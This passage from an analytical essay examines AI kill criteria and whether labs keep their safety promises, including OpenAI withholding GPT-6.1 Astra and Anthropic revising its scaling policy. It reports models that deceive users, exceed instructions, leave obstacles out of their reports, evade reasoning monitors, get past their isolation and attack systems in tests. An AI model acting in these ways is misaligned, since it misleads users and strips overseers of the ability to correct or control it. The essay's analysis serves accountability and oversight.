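Two months later, on 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. As Ray reports, OpenAI had described Astra as state-of-the-art in areas such as software engineering, cybersecurity and science. But OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model showed high levels of deception. It also went beyond what users had asked for without checking with them.

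*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) adds that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. A model that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did is potentially dangerous because it is hard to correct.

The decision had a commercial cost. OpenAI's annual developer conference was the next day, and some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. Jackson expected sceptics to dismiss the announcement as a way to make the company's technology look powerful, but pointed out that investors had been reacting badly to news about unsafe models, which made it a risky way to seek publicity.

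Researchers interviewed for the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* also welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and found it peculiar that anyone would debate whether to release it. Fazl Barez of Oxford wanted a way to find out how OpenAI had made its decision. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which suggests it had a standard for release, but outsiders don't know what that standard was or when the company set it.

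Meanwhile, the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, was already on the market. On the day OpenAI confirmed its decision about GPT-6.1, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but the institute still found the behaviour concerning. OpenAI's decision protected people from the new model but did not change what they could do with GPT-6 Astra. Withdrawing that model would have taken it from people who had built it into their work.

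### What came next

OpenAI said it would keep using the withheld model's base to build later versions while it worked on the safety failures. On 26 October, it published *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on GPT-6.1 Terra, another model in the series. On 17 November, seven weeks after cancelling the withheld model, it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports that the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost.

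Outside testers had some influence on GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of the model's safeguards against biological misuse. SecureBio received access on 26 October and reported its first findings four days later. With the separate filters around the model turned off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them. The early version had already refused these requests when the full safeguards were on, so the update restored a second layer of protection.

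It is less clear whether OpenAI fixed the problems that had stopped GPT-6.1. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the company's safety report. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 partly for a similar reason. The safety report's main findings compare GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, the previous release, so they don't show how much the new model improved on GPT-6.1.

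GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. In some tests, it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because a model that recognises tests may behave better in them than elsewhere. This is plausible but hard to confirm, since signs of recognition don't show how much the model changed its behaviour. Barez had warned in September that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem might leave the underlying cause in place.

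If the browser agent failed a launch test because it hid mistaken purchases from users, a company that wanted to relaunch it should publish the old and new versions' results on that test, then try both on a new test that engineers hadn't used while fixing the agent. Anthropic did part of this when it ran its harder browser test on an older model. Comparing versions of GPT-6.2 Astra this way would have shown whether the seven-week delay made the model safer or mostly more capable.

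### Has OpenAI kept its promise to block bad behaviour?

OpenAI's decisions since May 2025 give some evidence about its promise to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch. In its August 2025 safety report on GPT-5, OpenAI said it had made significant advances in reducing sycophancy. The report on GPT-6.1 Terra includes a test of whether the model avoids deceiving users. Behaviour has clearly become a bigger part of the company's reviews, but measuring a problem doesn't mean a bad result will stop a launch.

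OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that its promise can stop a launch. The company gave up the planned launch partly because of deception, one of the four behaviours listed in the promise. But this happened 16 months after the promise, when OpenAI was under much more pressure over safety and had also paused some training, so the promise may not have been the main reason.

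Other models launched even though their behaviour had worsened in some respects. According to OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6, the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users wanted in coding tasks, though it still rarely did so. Another example is GPT-6.2 Astra's tendency to leave out obstacles.

These launches don't necessarily break the promise. OpenAI agreed to formally consider such behaviour, not to block a launch over any decline, and a rule that strict would probably cause too many false alarms. But because OpenAI set no threshold, it can withhold one model and release another with a similar fault, and outsiders can't show that either decision broke the promise.

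In April 2025, experts had doubts about a model that had done well in measured tests, and OpenAI promised to act on such doubts in future. No public case clearly shows whether it has kept this part of its promise. Stopping GPT-6.1 Astra didn't require anyone to trust a tester's impression over good results, because the model's test results were poor. A clearer case would be a model that scored well and pleased its trial users, but that OpenAI withheld because experienced staff were uneasy. If this has happened, the company may have had no reason to announce it.

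### Why the cases can't give a compliance rate

These cases don't show how often AI companies follow their own kill criteria. Most companies keep their criteria secret or don't have any, and outsiders can't count breaches of rules they don't know. When a company withdraws a feature after a week of bad press, outsiders can't tell whether it followed a rule on time, followed one late or never had one.

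The cases that become public are also unusual. As an invented example, suppose two companies each have 100 features that breach a private criterion for withdrawal, and ten of each company's breaches become public. The first company withdraws 40 features, including eight of the ten public cases, where bad publicity forced it to act. The second withdraws 90, most of them before anyone outside notices, but keeps eight of the ten whose breaches became public. Judging by the public cases, the first company follows its criteria 80 percent of the time and the second 20 percent, but the true rates are 40 and 90 percent.

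Companies also control much of what outsiders learn. OpenAI described its pause of the long-running model once it had restored access and had a success to report. After the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, the company confirmed it. A company has much less reason to describe a feature that exceeded its limit and stayed on sale.

Researchers could track what happened to cancer drugs because the FDA's approvals and the follow-up trial results were public. An AI company could make similar research possible by publishing each year how many of its features had a kill criterion, how many met it, and what happened to each one that did. If the company kept the thresholds private, attackers would learn little about how to trigger a shutdown.

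The table separates withdrawals of public products from decisions made before release. "None known" means no published criterion is known, though the company may have had a private one.

| Case | Kind of decision | Published criterion | Trigger | Time taken | Did it return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Rollback of a public update | None known | Users' complaints and OpenAI's own monitoring | About five days from first release to full rollback | No, users went back to the previous version |
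| GPT-4o, August 2025 | Replacement of a public model | None known | The launch of GPT-5 | Immediate | Yes, within a week for paying users, until February 2026 |
| Grok image editing, from December 2025 | Restriction of a public feature | None known for this harm | Pressure from the public and governments | More than two weeks | X never fully withdrew it |
| Google Earth's AI feature, July 2026 | Withdrawal of a public feature | None known | Backlash | A day | Not known |
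| Meta's Instagram photo tool, July 2026 | Withdrawal of a public feature | None known | Backlash | Four days to a week | Not known |
| OpenAI's long-running model, 2026 | Pause in staff use | None known | Failures found during monitored use | Not disclosed | Yes, for limited staff use with new safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Cancelled launch | Deception named as a possible reason, but no threshold | Poor results on alignment tests | Not disclosed | No, but GPT-6.2 Astra followed seven weeks later |

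## Who can make an AI company keep its own criteria?

A company that writes its own kill criterion can also rewrite it, even in the week before it would have to withdraw the feature. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both had a reason to rewrite their own limits, because their newest models were approaching them. Those limits covered the training and release of whole models, not single features, but they are the best-documented examples of what happens to a promise to stop when a company may soon have to keep it.

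### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards required at each level of dangerous capability. PC Gamer quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outran its ability to follow its safety procedures.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which contains no such commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop if-then commitments in 2023, led the rewrite. Williams and Freund compare the old and new texts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

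| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that aren't ready in time | Anthropic implied that it would pause training and release | No commitment to pause |
| Security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves | A commitment for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must explain in writing how it has reduced the risks | No requirement at this level |
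| AI that doubles the pace of AI progress | A higher threshold with stricter safeguards | Anthropic must pursue the goals in its safety roadmap |
| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | A report on overall risk every three to six months |

The old promise was weaker than many readers believed. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version allowed this if another developer was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic put that exception in a footnote and, according to Williams and Freund, didn't correct the widespread impression that the pause was binding.

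The timing of the rewrite is awkward for Anthropic. One of the thresholds in its policy was for models that could do an entry-level researcher's job. On 10 February, the company wrote that it had decided Claude Opus 4.6 was below this threshold, but found it "increasingly difficult" to be confident and thought the assessment was too subjective (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold two weeks later. However, Anthropic hadn't used the doubt to avoid work, because it had already published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its developers, without waiting to establish that the model had reached the threshold.

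By November, Anthropic had met the higher threshold too. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing in which the company based this decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Version 3.0 does not require a pause at that point.

### What OpenAI's rule required at the Critical level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set a "Critical" level for cyberattack skills, similar to the top cyber tier in its later Frontier Governance Framework. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was to "halt further development" of a model at that level until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. OpenAI had not yet written that standard and expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

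Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra, got there first.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber skills in Astra, and paused work on the model that didn't meet new security requirements |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models, and kept its largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
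| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level, and judged its safeguards good enough for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra |
| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them got past its isolation |

OpenAI only partly followed the rule. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it stopped some work on Astra but continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls, whereas a literal halt would have stopped all of it. Even so, Fortune (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety concerns. The new precautions were also expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring alone adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

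It is hard to tell how much of this the written rule caused. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) directly links the partial pause of 7 August to the Critical threshold. OpenAI's account from September ties the two-week pause to a different cause, an incident shortly beforehand in which models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The pause that began on 20 September also followed a security failure, so OpenAI's broadest pauses came after something had already gone wrong.

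OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning, without first updating the framework. In late September, it was still working on a framework for safe training. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by two advocacy groups that want stronger oversight of OpenAI, objects that the company improvised safeguards that the framework was supposed to settle in advance. The company described those safeguards publicly, but outsiders had no earlier standard to check them against.

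One of the August changes is closer to a good kill criterion. If OpenAI's monitors find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff immediately. Unless staff can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. The deadline helps, but pausing by default when unsure helps more, because anyone who wants to continue has to show that the alarm is false.

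### The case that companies loosen limits when they have to obey them

Critics can point to several revisions that Anthropic made around the time it had trouble meeting a rule. In 2024, the company finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the deadline to six months. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, it stopped requiring them to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. In February 2026, it removed the researcher-level threshold, shortly after struggling to rule out that a model had reached it. Anthropic gave a reason for each change, some of them good, such as its argument that rushing tests makes them worse. But Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company changed requirements when they were inconvenient, and a limit is only useful if it still applies when it is inconvenient.

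Even if a company never pauses, its promise to do so makes releasing a model without proper safeguards more embarrassing. The promise also makes an actual pause a convincing warning to governments and rivals, because the company has given up something valuable. Williams and Freund doubt that a published report admitting to unacceptable risk would have the same effect if the company released the model anyway. They also worry that other developers will copy Anthropic's weaker commitments without copying its new reports.

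A more practical criticism is that OpenAI wrote its Critical standard in the situation kill criteria are supposed to prevent. The company had 16 months to write one between publishing the framework and issuing its first warning about Astra. By the time it did, it had a valuable model waiting. The people deciding what was safe enough already knew what Astra could do and how much work a strict standard would delay.

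### The case for revising the rules

Anthropic's first defence is that risk is hard to measure (Anthropic, 2026). Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue that their risk is clearly low. But passing those tests doesn't show that a model would help someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A company can therefore set a threshold that seems precise and still be unable to tell whether a model has crossed it.

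Some of the old requirements may also have been impossible for one company to meet alone. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that protecting a model from the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. If Anthropic stopped until it could protect its models this well, a less careful developer might take the lead. Semafor reports that an executive said unilateral commitments make little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

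The best argument for revision is that milder consequences should make staff more candid. If declaring that a model has reached a threshold means an expensive pause, they have a strong reason to decide that it hasn't. Anthropic's behaviour since the revision fits this theory. In November it declared a threshold met on the basis of forecasts, before its current models had clearly reached it. In its 9 November safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, it had concluded, with some uncertainty, that that model was still below the threshold. The drawback is that a declaration with few consequences also does less to protect people.

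OpenAI prefers judgement for a different reason. A model can become more dangerous and better behaved at the same time. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking exercises and opportunities to cheat by attacking the systems around them. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 percent of harmful cyber requests designed to get past its training, compared with 59 percent for Sol. A rule based only on Astra's hacking skills would have left out these improvements.

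But judgement on full evidence depends on who gathers and weighs it. The same figures mean that about 1 in 12 harmful requests got past Astra's own refusals, leaving other safeguards to catch them, and OpenAI didn't publish the rate it would have considered too high. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. Less than four weeks after the release, the UK's AI Security Institute reported its concerns about the model's unauthorised attacks in simulations. OpenAI can also decide to stop, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra that month, but these results are a good reason not to leave the decision entirely to the developer.

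Neither side's account fits all of Anthropic's record. The company applied its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025 without being sure that its model had reached the relevant threshold, and has kept them since. It describes their cost as reasonable. It abandoned the rules that it expected to be very burdensome or impossible to follow alone. Some revisions also made the policy stricter, such as one in March 2025 that added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programs. Anthropic seems to have kept its promises when the burden was manageable, which is better than ignoring them but well short of an unconditional commitment.

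Most of the companies' arguments are weaker when applied to a single feature. Counting hijacked payments is much easier than deciding whether a model could help build a weapon. Turning off a browser agent for a month wouldn't let a reckless rival take the lead in dangerous research, though the company might lose some customers. The company can also relaunch the agent if it turns out to have been safe. Anyone who accepts Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pause commitment can still expect it to obey a kill criterion for Claude in Chrome, if it sets one.

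A company worried about rivals can still set conditions for relaxing its limits. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it relax safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. But OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also stay more protective than the rival. A company could write a similar exception for its browser agent, which would at least prevent it from relaxing its limits by vaguely citing "the competitive situation".

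### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In the experiments on executives, bringing in a new decision maker reduced escalation but didn't end it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company, could serve as such a decision maker. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025, they secured the committee's power to require safeguards, including stopping a model's release. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must also consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

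The committee has used this power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He also said that its requests for more information had delayed other releases, and he reported no resistance from the company. Sworn testimony about decisions the committee made is better evidence than a corporate policy.

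However, the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Two requests could be a lot or very few, depending on how many releases the committee reviewed and how many deserved a delay. The lack of resistance could mean that OpenAI respects the committee's authority, or that the committee asked only for delays the company could easily accept.

The testimony provides even less evidence about live products, and withdrawing a product is harder than delaying a launch. No public evidence shows that the committee has ever ordered a withdrawal. OpenAI hasn't explained how it defines the "safety and security" decisions that need the committee's approval, so it isn't clear that a decision about a browser agent's bad purchases would count.

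An independent committee also needs to hear about problems in time. According to Not For Private Gain, on 27 June 2026 OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to one of the company's cyber evaluations but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, AI agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face followed. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the earlier warnings. If it didn't, its members were in much the same position as the senior NASA managers who approved Challenger's launch without knowing about the waivers.

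The committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of staff dedicated to helping them oversee the company. In September, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who didn't sit on the company's board. For a feature that can do harm within hours, the committee would need a monitoring system that alerts its members directly and someone on call with the authority to act.

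Outside reviewers can provide some of the missing independence. METR examined part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with access to extensive private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact confidential information from the review, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so.

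In April, Anthropic also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company's public mission, the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers. OpenAI has begun hosting assessors from METR and three other organisations, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Reviewers with this much access can expose a bad decision but cannot reverse it themselves.

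### What European and Californian law adds

The European Union and California have turned parts of these voluntary policies into legal duties. The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, is mandatory for the largest developers.

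| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | Duties from 2 August 2025, with enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 |
| Main duty | Set criteria for acceptable risk, and go ahead only if the model meets them | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| If the risk becomes unacceptable | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary | Do what the company's own framework requires |
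| If the company changes its rules | Record the reasons and give the new version to the EU's AI Office | Publish the new version and the reasons within 30 days |
| Maximum fine | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

The Code instructs companies to take a model off the market if its risks are no longer acceptable, an instruction missing from OpenAI's public framework. It also calls on companies to define measurable levels of risk and leave a safety margin. The AI Act itself allows the European Commission to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power is the closest the law comes to a kill criterion for AI models, but each company still proposes its own definition of acceptable risk.

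SB 53 leaves even more to the company. A developer can be fined for not withdrawing a model after a certain event only if it had promised to. A company can also legally weaken its framework if it publishes and explains the change. The law would therefore have made a revision like Anthropic's more visible but wouldn't have prevented it.

These duties may discourage ambitious promises. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the duties. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework, and points out that it omits the commitment to stop development at the Critical level and mostly covers publicly released models. When OpenAI published the new framework in May, the company described the older one as the foundation of its approach, with practices that go beyond the law. But if only the new framework is legally binding, which is likely but untested,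 OpenAI can break its strictest promises without risking a fine under SB 53. Anthropic has also written a separate document for legal compliance.

European fines can be much larger than Californian ones. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than an hour, so a single Californian fine of that size would hardly affect its decision to keep a profitable product. The maximum European fine for the same company would be $300 million, or about eleven days' revenue. A finding that the company broke its own safety rules could cost it far more in lost customers and lawsuits than the Californian fine.

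There has been little enforcement to learn from. Critics have claimed that OpenAI broke SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. OpenAI treated the model as having "High" cyber skills, the level below Critical, and its framework lists protections against misbehaviour for large-scale internal use of such models. But the framework also describes the danger as arising "in conjunction with" an ability to work alone for long periods, and OpenAI argued that the requirement applied only to models with both. Only California's attorney general can sue for a fine under the law, so critics can't ask a court to settle what the framework requires. Not For Private Gain's September report mentions the accusation but no penalty. By early December, the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months, too short a time to judge how it will use them.

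Both laws also focus on catastrophes. SB 53 defines a catastrophe much as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework defines severe harm, so a browser agent could waste its users' money for years without causing one under that definition. Ordinary consumer law is more relevant to such losses. In the United States, a company that advertises a limit on its agent's losses and secretly ignores it may be deceiving its customers, which is illegal regardless of what its safety framework requires.

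A law could reduce the pressure from rivals more than any company's promise, because every company would have to stop at the same point. Williams and Freund argue that if competition is the real obstacle to pausing, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), has since called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Under such a law, companies would still decide when to withdraw most features.

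### Publishing limits, logging waivers and giving users a fallback

A company can make its criteria harder to ignore without waiting for a regulator. It can start by publishing them in a form that lets readers compare versions. Anthropic does this with its scaling policy, and most of the criticism described here was possible because anyone can read the old and new texts side by side. Publication didn't stop Anthropic from removing its pause, though. For a single feature, a company could go further by applying stricter limits immediately but looser ones only to the next trial. The browser agent's managers could then argue for a limit of ten hijacked payments in the next trial, but they couldn't raise the current trial's limit after the sixth.

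Some people will still ask for exceptions, and they should have to explain why in a log. Before any waiver takes effect, the company should record the exact wording of the rule, the latest figures, who asked for the waiver and who approved it. The entry should also include an end date, as GitLab's exceptions do, and a result that would prove the reason wrong. For example, if engineers say they have fixed the security flaw that let criminals hijack the agent, the waiver could end automatically after one more hijacked payment. An outside committee could read such an entry in a few minutes.

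Anthropic's public review of its first policy shows that a company can be frank about its lapses. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had run tests late and that some evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Small admissions like these give outsiders a record to compare with later behaviour. But logging a bad reason for a waiver doesn't justify the waiver, and managers can learn to write the same convincing paragraph every month. Publishing the number of waivers each year would make that harder.

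A fallback instead reduces what the company and its users lose when the company obeys the rule. OpenAI could reverse its flattering GPT-4o update within days partly because the previous version was ready to use. If the browser agent had to stop buying things, it could still find the right train and fill in the form, then let the user check the details and pay. Users would lose some convenience but could still book the train, and the company would have a weaker excuse for delay.

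The company has to build the fallback before launch and test it regularly, ideally when it rehearses the kill switch. That costs money, and the team will be tempted to drop a mode that hardly anyone uses. The fallback must also avoid the fault that caused the shutdown. If a hijacked page can change the address on a form as easily as it can trigger a payment, a user who glances at the total and clicks "pay" could still send the money to a stranger. In that case, the safer fallback is to list suitable trains and link to the railway's own website.
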